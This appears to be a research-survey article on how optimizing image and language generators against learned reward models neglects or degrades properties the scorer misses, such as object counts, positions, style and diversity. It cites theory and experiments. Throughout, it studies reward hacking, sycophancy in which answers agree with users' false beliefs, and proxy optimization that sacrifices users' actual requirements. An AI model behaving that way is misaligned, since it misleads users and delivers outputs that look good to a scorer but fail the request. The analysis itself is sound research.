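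| Right count, attractive images | Right count, plain images | Random image | Best of 4 | Very large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 41.25% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 58.75% | 60% |

Ideal KL-regularized training gives the same results as best-of-4 when $\beta$ is about 0.37, because attractive images then also make up 15/16 of the output. The covariance in the first row starts at $-0.05$, so increasing $\lambda$ by 0.1 would lower the property's frequency by about half a percentage point.

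The last column shows the worst case, because no amount of optimization can make the count less reliable than it is among the attractive images. This kind of degradation comes entirely from a pattern already in the starting generator's output, so a developer can look for it before training by checking the count in a sample of images and comparing the average scores of the correct and wrong ones.

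Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This pattern carried over between generators, since the answers used to measure the scores came from a different model than the answers used for selection. Unlike a property the scorer ignores, sycophancy affects the reward models' scores, raising or lowering them, and the test confirms the direction of the change in sycophancy more than its size.

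For images, it is hard to guess whether the covariance is positive or negative. Crowded pictures may look worse than pictures with a single sign, so a higher count would tend to come with a lower score. But badly distorted pictures may have the wrong count more often, so a correct count would tend to come with a higher score. When Su and colleagues used PickScore to choose among FLUX.1-Schnell's images, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points between 4 and 50 candidates, which is close to neglect over this range.

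### A correct count that barely changes the score

A scorer can respond to a property and still have almost no effect on it. Suppose an image's score is its finish plus 0.1 if the count is right. Finish has a variance of 1 across the generator's images, and half the images have the right count, independently of finish. The count then contributes $0.1^2 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$ to the score's variance, about 0.25% of the total.

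This scorer would get every item right in a counting test that pairs one image with two captions, because the image's finish affects both scores equally and the correct caption always scores 0.1 higher. Given two different images, one correct and one wrong, it would rank the correct one higher only about 53% of the time. Yu and Lu found 53% to 57% agreement between PickScore and GenEval 2, so correctness may contribute about this little to the scores real scorers give.

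Optimization divides its effect in proportion to these variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show this for a score that is the sum of a true reward and independent noise. If the true reward is normally distributed and so is the noise, the expected gain in true reward is the gain in score multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

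In the stop-sign example, finish is the noise. If it is normally distributed, ideal training at $\lambda = 2$ raises the average finish by two standard deviations, a level that only about one in 44 of the original images reached. The share of images with the right count rises from 50% to 55%. If a correct count added 1 to the score instead of 0.1, the same amount of optimization would raise that share to 88%. Selecting the best of 50 images with the scorer that adds 0.1 would give about 56%.

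More optimization eventually helps in this example, because an image can have both a fine finish and the right count. But for 90% of the images to be correct, $\lambda$ would have to be about 22, which would raise the average finish by 22 standard deviations. Long before that, a real generator would produce images unlike anything in the scorer's training data.

### Groups with equal scores

Group-relative training uses only the differences between scores within a group. If every image in a group has the same score, the standard deviation is zero, and implementations usually set the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward's contribution to the gradient then vanishes, leaving only the KL penalty. If the scorer gave the same score to a group of equally attractive images, some with four stop signs and some with three, the generator would learn nothing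 about counts from them.

Exact ties are rare with a scorer that outputs continuous values, but common with a pass-or-fail reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates how often they occur. If each output passes with probability $q$ and a group has $G$ outputs, the share of groups without any contrast is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

If a generator draws four signs 10% of the time, about 8% of its 24-image groups will have no image with four signs. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, about 62% will have none. In the other groups, where $k$ of the $G$ images pass, the size of a training step is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ even after dividing by the standard deviation, so groups that split evenly have the largest effect.

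Near-ties cause a different problem. *Expand and Prune* (2025) found that many rewards in an image generator's groups cluster near the average, where advantages are small, so a few outlying images provide much of the training signal. If the scorer ignores the count, those images got their unusual rewards for some other reason.

### Properties that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, go further and predict from a theoretical model that optimization drives neglected properties to their worst possible values. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, each with a lower bound. The user's utility $U$ increases with every attribute, but the AI system's proxy objective depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute.

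Their Theorem 1 concerns any proxy that increases with each attribute it includes. If optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for an included attribute. Using them there would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the optimum.

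This alone doesn't make the final state bad, since the gains could outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which they don't. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Then, for any $u$, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the user's utility to $u$ or below, provided the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but whose proxy covers only the first two. Utility rises at first, then falls as the system keeps reducing diversity and community well-being.

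Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that Theorem 2 depends heavily on the lower bound. In one of his examples, utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither can be negative, and a state is possible only if $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing happiness alone ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This lowers utility if $x$ and $y$ both start at 3, but raises it slightly if both start at 2. The compactness condition also excludes any utility with a floor, such as the utility of an image that simply passes or fails a requirement.

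Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Theorem 1 then implies that optimization eventually does harm. The second requirement probably holds for a user who needs exactly four stop signs, since an attractive picture with the wrong number is useless to them.

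### Does a correct count compete with attractiveness?

Theorem 1 also requires that reducing the omitted attribute always allows an increase in a rewarded one. This seems doubtful for counts. Four signs take up more of the picture than three, but a photographer can take an excellent picture of either, and removing a sign from an attractive image doesn't generally improve it.

A prompt for a white background fits the theorem better. Liu, Du and colleagues found that PickScore tends to favour rich detail over large blank areas. Filling part of the background with texture may therefore raise the score while removing some of the white that the prompt asked for. The same would apply to a flat vector logo if the scorer favours photographic detail. In such cases, the scorer penalizes meeting the requirement rather than ignoring it, so the covariance should be negative.

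The candidates are a limited resource in selection. If two of four images have the right count, a system that requires the right count must choose the more attractive of two instead of the most attractive of four. With a normally distributed finish, this lowers the expected finish of the selected image from about 1.03 standard deviations above average to 0.56. The KL penalty creates a similar limit in training, since it penalizes any movement away from the starting generator. But optimizing for a scorer that ignores the count doesn't use any of this limited resource to make the count less accurate. If count and finish are independent, the share of images with the right count stays at its starting level and doesn't fall to zero as Theorem 1 would suggest.

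Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar remedy, which is to require the system to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy otherwise matches the user's utility, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. A KL penalty is a much weaker safeguard because it limits the total change in the distribution without singling out the properties that the scorer omits.

### Scorers that include everything but weigh it wrongly

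Most reward models give counts some weight, but too little. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) extends the theory to this case. Its "tradeoff proxies" increase with every attribute the user cares about, but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate. The paper calls a proxy $\eta$-catastrophic if unlimited optimization brings the expected true value to $\eta$ or below, whatever the starting distribution and optimization method.

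Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the possible states are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on this frontier has a true value of $\eta$ or less. In one of their examples, a system buys ingredients for a restaurant, and its objective combines the number of meals with customer satisfaction. If the exchange rate between the two is wrong, the system can maximize the number of meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

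For stop signs, the result again depends on whether the count and the finish conflict. If the most attractive image could also have four signs, it would be the only point on the frontier, and unlimited optimization would reach it with any scorer that gave both properties some weight. If the most attractive image had three signs, a scorer with a small enough weight on the count would select it. The theorem describes unlimited optimization. At realistic strengths, the count may improve very little even without a conflict, as the earlier example with a weight of 0.1 shows.

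Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can be accurate on average and still lead unlimited optimization to the worst state. In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a proxy can match the user's values everywhere except at the worst state, which it gives the top score. They prove only that such proxies exist and don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They describe a similar construction for continuous worlds as "not particularly natural".

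### Scores that keep rising while quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 how overall quality changes as optimization continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its outputs.

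They measured the strength of optimization by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 2.9 for 50 candidates. The gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

The constants depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, even though the proxy's own score keeps rising. The researchers chose the first formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The decline was smaller with larger proxies.

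The covariance rule helps interpret these curves if $g$ is the gold score instead of a correct count. Under ideal training, the gold score peaks when its covariance with the proxy on the current outputs falls to zero. In Gao and colleagues' model, a proxy that only adds independent noise to the true reward would keep a positive covariance with it, so such noise can explain disappointing gains but not a decline. They attribute the decline mainly to outputs that differ from the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond its range of lengths.

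Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

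$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization has little to offer, and going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 10%. In their model, every comparison depends on the whole of the true reward. Extra comparisons would help even less with a property that hardly affects people's choices.

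### Where trained networks depart from the ideal

The exponential reweighting describes the end point of perfect training, and real training usually stops well before it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a scorer gives similar scores to the outputs that a language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them all correctly. The minimum training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. In their experiments, a less accurate scorer with more varied scores sometimes led to better results than the true reward. A positive covariance may therefore produce little improvement within a normal training run.

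The KL penalty may also work differently than its formula suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

A network also can't adjust the probability of each image separately, because the same weights produce all of them. After a small gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on the average score, the share of correct images changes by approximately

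$$\epsilon\;\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[g]\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. This product can be positive or negative even when the covariance is zero. An adjustment that makes surfaces glossier, for example, might also make neighbouring signs merge. Shared weights can help too, since a generator that learns to place objects correctly for some prompts may do so for others, whereas the ideal formula treats each prompt separately.

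Training also changes the generator's images, which can change the covariance between count and score. A developer who finds no link between the two in the starting generator's images can predict only how ideal training would begin. After a few hundred steps, the generator may adopt a style in which attractive images more often have the wrong count, so the developer needs to repeat the comparison as training continues.

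## What image generators neglect after training on preference scores

Experiments on real generators have produced conflicting results on whether training on preference scores makes images less faithful to their prompts. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv2, its images became more attractive but matched their prompts less well. In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) raised a different generator's GenEval accuracy from 63.3% to 69.0% by training it on PickScore, and to 67.4% by training it on HPSv2.1.

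### Four rewards for one generator

Hong and colleagues used Janus-Pro, which builds an image token by token, much as a language model writes text. They trained versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using four different rewards:

- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

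Each run was planned for about 3,000 training steps, and eight scores were tracked. With HPSv2 as the reward, the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores rose while the Grounding DINO and ORM scores fell clearly. Shortly after step 1,200, the scores in this run began to collapse. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM instead improved the match with the prompt by these two measures and lowered the scores for appearance. VQAScore, which also measures the match with the prompt and judges positions far better than HPSv2 does, showed no consistent upward trend under any of the rewards.

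The team then tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of the world. For example, given a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, a generator should produce an image of mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Reward used in training | Consistency, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B |
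|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.416 | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.445 | 0.410 | 0.517 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.478 | 0.481 | 0.570 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.426 | 0.576 | 0.661 |

By this measure, HPSv2 training made the smaller generator more faithful to its prompts and the larger one slightly less so. On a second benchmark, the smaller generator's prompt-matching score hardly changed (0.506 before and 0.507 after). These results weaken the evidence from the training curves that HPSv2 training harms prompt-following, although neither benchmark focuses on counts or positions.

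At both sizes, combining HPSv2 with the detector gave higher consistency than either reward alone. Hong and colleagues call this a partial remedy, because the images still had the oversaturated colours typical of HPSv2 training. Generators trained on the detector or ORM alone came to produce simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.

### Flaws that every reward missed

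Generators trained on each of the four rewards produced images with structural faults, which Hong and colleagues call artifacts. Tennis rackets were bent in impossible ways, people had duplicated limbs, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove them, the team collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had an artifact. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean image the higher score.

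| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION Aesthetic Predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 did no better than chance, and the LAION predictor more often gave the flawed image the higher score. HPSv2.1 and the LAION predictor were highly accurate on MJ-Bench's quality pairs, but the flaws there were deliberate damage such as blur. An extra limb drawn with the same light and texture as the rest of the picture is probably harder for these scorers to detect.

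Grounding DINO and ORM failed differently, giving both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. When the scores differed, they favoured the clean image about three times in four. An object detector can find a tennis racket whether or not its frame is bent, so its score often doesn't reward a generator more for drawing the frame correctly.

The team added its own scorer, ArtifactReward, which uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The team found the wording of the question through an automatic search over about 200 labelled images. A language model proposed revisions based on the cases the current question got wrong, and the search kept the versions that best separated clean images from flawed ones. The final question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, odd placement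 and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate styles. The team tuned the question on images similar to those in the test, which gave ArtifactReward an advantage over the other scorers.

Adding an artifact penalty to HPSv2 during training greatly increased realism on WISE, as the first table shows, but lowered the smaller generator's aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. Consistency hardly changed, and the larger generator remained slightly less consistent than before any training. The penalty mainly reduced artifacts and did little for the other things HPSv2 misses.

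TextNorm, an older remedy from 2024, corrects an existing scorer instead of adding another. It compares an image's score for its own prompt with its scores for altered versions of that prompt. Visual appeal that raises the score for every version therefore has little effect on the corrected score. The same work introduced a benchmark of human judgements about whether generated images match their prompts. The scores from reward models of the time often didn't match those judgements.

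### GenEval task by task

Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with SERF, a method that uses the scorer's gradient. The generator first produces a finished image $x_1$, and the scorer supplies the gradient $\nabla R(x_1)$ for that image. SERF then adds a random amount of noise to the image and trains the generator on the noisy version $x_t$ with the loss

$$\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t) - \nabla R(x_1)\big\rVert^2$$

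where $v$ is the generator's prediction of the direction from noise to image. The target is the original generator's prediction, $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$, shifted by the gradient. The original generator thus acts as an anchor, much as it does in a KL penalty. The team computed one gradient per image and reused it for four noisy versions.

One experiment compared SERF with four other gradient-based methods, each limited to 300 updates. The checkpoint closest to a target score was chosen from each run. The target was high enough for a substantial gain but below the level of obvious reward hacking. The chosen checkpoints then generated 16 images for each of 200 GenEval prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

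| Training | One object | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 78.8 | 49.3 | 78.0 | 22.7 | 51.9 | 63.3 |
| SERF, PickScore | 99.9 | 85.4 | 57.1 | 82.6 | 27.4 | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| SERF, HPSv2.1 | 99.8 | 84.7 | 56.0 | 80.4 | 26.3 | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, PickScore | 98.7 | 88.4 | 60.4 | 85.9 | 27.2 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
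| DRaFT-LV, PickScore | 99.3 | 75.1 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 18.2 | 33.1 | 56.1 |

Training with SERF and PickScore removed about 31% of the generator's errors on two objects, 21% on colours, 15% on counting and only 6% on position. After training, the generator still failed almost three position prompts in four. In percentage points, scores rose by 7.7 on counting and 4.7 on position, compared with 4.6 on colours and 0.5 on single objects, which had almost no room to improve.

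Some of the gain on position probably comes from drawing both objects more often, not from placing them better. An image passes this task only if both objects are present, and PickScore is fairly good at detecting a missing object. If the position prompts behaved like the two-object prompts, the original generator drew both objects about 79% of the time and placed them correctly in 29% of those cases. Training raised these figures to 85% and 32%, so drawing both objects more often would account for about two fifths of the gain. Random placement among the four possible relations would be right roughly a quarter of the time, so even the trained generator does only slightly better than chance. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the same generator reaches 99% on position when GenEval's own checks supply the reward, so the low score isn't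 due to a lack of ability.

Position accuracy changed by about a point or less in six of the ten sets of results from the five methods and two scorers. This is close to the neglect that the covariance account predicts for a property unrelated to the score, and it agrees with Ba and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

The improvement in counting is harder to explain, because PickScore and HPSv2 score near chance on CV-Bench's counting questions. Training may help partly by making objects better formed, since a generator that merges two neighbouring birds into one ugly shape also gets the count wrong.

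### Training on preferences without a scorer

A generator can also learn from preference pairs directly, with no reward model in between. If position accuracy stayed low here too, the scorers' encoders couldn't be the only cause. The standard method is Diffusion-DPO. It adds noise to both images in a pair and measures how much better the generator under training removes the noise than the starting generator does. Write $\delta^+$ for this improvement on the preferred image and $\delta^-$ for the improvement on the other one. The loss is

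$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\delta^+ - \delta^-]\big)$$

so the improvement plays the part that the score plays in the Bradley–Terry model.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToPO* that Diffusion-DPO applies each preference evenly across the whole picture. If people preferred one picture of a robot because the "42" on its chest was legible, most of the training signal would still come from the background, pose and lighting. ToPO runs the starting generator on both images with the same added noise and gives more weight to places and noise levels where the generator's errors on the two images differ. It then uses the generator's cross-attention, which links words to image regions, to favour regions tied to words in the prompt.

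The team trained on 851,293 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. The table gives GenEval accuracy in percent for SDXL, an older Stable Diffusion model, after training with ToPO and four other methods. The results for the other four methods come from checkpoints that other groups had released, so the models' training differed in more than the method.

| Training | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
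|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 41.9 | 87.2 | 12.8 | 26.5 | 57.8 |
| Preferred images only | 72.7 | 35.6 | 86.7 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 54.6 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 84.3 | 45.0 | 86.4 | 10.8 | 29.8 | 59.2 |
| InPO | 81.1 | 47.5 | 87.5 | 11.3 | 24.5 | 58.3 |
| MaPO | 79.0 | 38.1 | 88.0 | 12.3 | 25.0 | 56.9 |
| ToPO | 84.1 | 49.2 | 90.7 | 16.8 | 29.4 | 61.7 |

Position scores fell slightly with every method except ToPO. Each decline is too small to mean much on its own, since two points correspond to about eight images out of 400. Changes in counting scores ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 7.

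The contrast is clearer on T2I-CompBench, a second benchmark with 300 prompts per category. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's score for colour from 0.63 to 0.72 and for texture from 0.56 to 0.64, but its score for spatial relations only from 0.218 to 0.226. ToPO's results on all three were almost the same as Diffusion-DPO's, so its GenEval gain on position didn't carry over to this benchmark. With the much weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO raised the spatial score from 0.11 to 0.18.

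In a test with 300 controlled cases, ToPO gave words for colour, shape and texture 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words elsewhere in the prompt. It gave number words and spatial words 6% and 8% less, but neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. A plausible reason for the lack of extra weight is that a picture of four stop signs differs from a picture of three in many places, none of which corresponds to the word "four".

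Yet counting was one of ToPO's largest gains, rising from 37.2% to 49.7% with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The starting checkpoint, which had already been fine-tuned on preferred images, accounts for 4 points of this. Replacing ToPO's weights with uniform ones lowered the score to 44.2%, but halving or doubling $\beta$ lowered it about as much, to 44.1% and 43.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and these swings suggest that part of the remaining gain is luck.

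These results make it less likely that CLIP's weaknesses alone explain why position improves so little. Diffusion-DPO uses no CLIP-based scorer, though the generators it trains do use CLIP text encoders. If people's choices rarely depend on whether a mug is left or right of a plate, training on those choices won't teach a generator to place the mug correctly, with or without a reward model.

### Why the results disagree

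Hong et al. and Passaro et al. used different generators and training methods, trained for different lengths of time, and judged the images differently. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, but the results give some indication of which ones matter.

How much accuracy a generator loses in preference training may depend partly on how accurate it was beforehand. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* reports that, before any preference training, Janus-Pro-7B gets 79% of GenEval's position prompts right and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gets 24%. Any general disturbance can harm a generator that places objects well, but one that places them almost at random has little accuracy to lose. On WISE, the larger and better Janus-Pro lost consistency and the smaller one gained, which fits this explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because DRaFT-LV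 also lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy, most of all on colours and attribute binding.

Of the factors that may affect accuracy, the training method has the best evidence. Passaro and colleagues trained the same generator on PickScore with different methods, keeping the guidance and the number of updates the same. The runs ended with similar PickScores, but overall accuracy ranged from 56% with DRaFT-LV to 71% with Adjoint Matching. So whether accuracy falls doesn't depend only on what the scorer misses. Side effects of the network's shared weights probably matter too.

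Too little pull toward the original generator may explain DRaFT-LV's losses, but the evidence is mixed. Passaro and colleagues tuned the strength of the reward relative to that pull for the other four methods, but tuned only the learning rate for DRaFT-LV. DRaFT-LV's images were also the furthest from the original generator's by FID, a measure of the difference between two sets of images (221, compared with 145 for SERF). But Adjoint Matching moved the second furthest, at 192, and had the highest GenEval accuracy. Distance alone is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy, and a stronger KL penalty wouldn't necessarily protect counts and positions. The team tried several reward strengths but ran GenEval only on the selected ones, so the penalty's effect is still unknown.

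Hong and colleagues followed their generator until it collapsed, while Passaro and colleagues chose checkpoints that showed no pronounced reward hacking. Accuracy could depend on the length of training, rising at first as objects become better formed and falling later. Running GenEval throughout one long training run would test this. Comparing step counts across papers would not, because the amount of training in a step varies. Su and colleagues' generator, trained on a scorer without CrossPairs, was already losing accuracy within 50 iterations.

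Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without guidance, and Passaro and colleagues trained the same generator with it. Guidance alone raises the untrained generator's PickScore from 19.8 to 21.5, about as much as training then adds. Perhaps guidance keeps the prompt's influence strong while training changes the look of the images, which would help explain why GenEval fell in the first experiment and rose in the second. The two experiments also used different scorers and training methods, so this explanation is a guess.

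The decline in Hong and colleagues' training curves was measured with Grounding DINO and ORM, which can contradict each other. Grounding DINO scored two images of "a photo of a bird above a scissors" at 1.0, the maximum, while ORM scored both at 0. HPSv2 training also makes colours unnatural, which may cause a detector to miss objects that a person would see. GenEval counts only objects found with at least 90% confidence, so sharper objects might raise its counting score even if their number stayed the same. People could check both possibilities by counting objects in a few hundred images from before and after training, but neither paper reports such a count.

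Another experiment by Passaro and colleagues also suggests that the training method matters. They rewarded images for changing as little as possible under JPEG compression, regardless of the prompt. All five methods produced smoother images. At roughly equal rewards, the average ImageReward score was 1.02 with SERF, 0.66 with DRaFT-LV and −0.07 with Adjoint Matching, although Adjoint Matching had optimized the reward somewhat further. Adjoint Matching did worst here despite doing best on GenEval after PickScore training, so a developer can't assume that one method will generally preserve properties the scorer ignores.

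The two papers conflict less in their results for each category than in their main claims. Preference training can improve overall GenEval accuracy, mostly by making the requested objects appear and take the right form, but it has not produced a generator that reliably puts one object to the left of another.

### Styles that lose to the scorer's taste

GenEval has no prompts about style or background, so a generator could improve on all six of its tasks while ignoring both. The generator that Su and colleagues trained on HPSv3 ignored style when it drew a photorealistic portrait instead of the requested vector logo. They describe a wider tendency to produce photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt. A generator trained on ImageReward followed prompts reasonably well, but its images looked less sharp and polished.

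Training seems to have replaced the requested style with one that scores higher, which goes further than neglect. The photographs in HPSv3's training data are a likely reason. If they usually ranked above generated images, the scorer may have learned to favour photographic detail even when a prompt rules it out.

Passaro and colleagues saw a related oddity after training on HPSv2.1. Two of the methods they compared, VGG-Flow and RSM, sometimes produced animals with human-like faces. Both observations come from selected images, and neither team measured how often they occur. A simple test would be to prompt for styles the scorer rates low, such as line drawings or large empty backgrounds, and have people record how often the images match the prompt before and after training.

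### What the prompt leaves open

Most prompts leave many details unspecified. "A photo of a doctor" could show a person of any age, sex or race, in any setting. Users may want variety, but a reward model scores one image at a time, so it can't measure variety across a set of images. If one kind of doctor scores slightly higher than the others, training keeps making that kind more common, and the reward model doesn't penalize the images for resembling each other.

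Passaro and colleagues measured variety as the average difference between 16 images made for the same prompt. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, guidance alone roughly halved the untrained generator's variety, from 0.248 to 0.128. At similar PickScores, training reduced it further, to 0.095 with SERF, 0.063 with DRaFT-LV and 0.059 with Adjoint Matching. Adjoint Matching lost the most variety but had the highest GenEval accuracy. GenEval, like PickScore, judges each image separately, so 16 nearly identical pictures of a correct scene would all pass.

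The scorer's preferences also determine which kinds of image remain after optimization. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues studied this in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) using ReNO, which adjusts an image's starting noise without changing the generator. They compared the people in images from three fast generators before and after this adjustment.

When prompts didn't mention race or sex, ImageReward and HPS had the strongest effect on race. After optimization, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images that had shown Black people as showing White people. It also labelled more than 39% of the images that had shown women as showing men with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP. The labels record only how someone appears in a picture, so some of these changes may reflect lighting or skin tone more than a different person.

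A second set of prompts specified the person, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", but not the clothing or pose. Optimizing for PickScore increased the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest increase in the share of flagged images for any pair of generator and scorer was 25 points.

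The researchers then scored sets of images that differed mainly in the race or sex of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked the images of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked those of Black people last. For prompts about occupations, scores followed the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. These preferences match the direction of the changes in race, so the changes are unlikely to be a side effect of altering the noise.

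The scorer reacts to a doctor's race even when the prompt doesn't specify one, which is the opposite of missing a requested detail. The doctor's race can change while the image still meets every requirement of the prompt, so checking those requirements wouldn't detect the change. Training a generator's weights on the same scores could have a broader effect than ReNO because it would change the images for every user. Abdel Magid and colleagues' optimization experiments don't measure the effect of such training, which may differ in size because training changes many images at once and usually includes some penalty for leaving the original distribution.

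## What language reward models miss, and what models trained on them neglect

Developers also train language models using reward models, and a written answer can fail a request in similar ways to an image. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a drug trial in exactly three bullet points. The drug helped adults under 60, but the trial included nobody older. A reward model may score a fluent summary that has four points and leaves out the important caveat about age higher than a plainer one that gets both right.

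### Image errors and their counterparts in text

| Requirement | Error in an image | Error in a text |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The mug is on the wrong side of the plate | "The contractor sued the bank", when the bank sued the contractor |
| Negation | A shirt has logos when the prompt asked for none | "Take with alcohol", when the source advised against it |
| Order | None in a single picture | "Remove the cover, then switch off the power" |
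| Count | Three stop signs instead of four | Four items in a list of exactly three, or 140 words with a limit of 100 |
| Secondary content | The background isn't white | The answer ignores the fifth instruction in a long prompt, or a summary omits a caveat |

Language and image reward models make similar errors, but the causes are less alike. Unlike CLIP, a language reward model processes the prompt and the answer together in a single network, and it has no image encoder that could lose spatial information. "The bank sued the contractor" and its reverse are different inputs, and language models learn to use word order because predicting text depends on it. They also accept long prompts, so the fifth instruction reaches the network. If a language reward model misses a reversed relation, it is probably because the relation has little weight in the score. Preference training can cause this,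 as it does for images, because people may choose a fluent summary despite a flaw in its fourth bullet point.

Language models process tokens instead of letters, which makes a rule such as "avoid the letter u" hard to check. Omissions are also hard to detect, because every sentence in a summary that leaves something out may still be true. The scorer has to compare the summary with the source and judge which missing details mattered.

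### Reacting too much and too little

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, distinguish robustness, which means giving similar scores to inputs with the same meaning, from sensitivity to changes in meaning. A scorer that gave every answer a 5 would be perfectly robust but completely insensitive, so a good result on one measure does not rule out a bad result on the other.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with both faults. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

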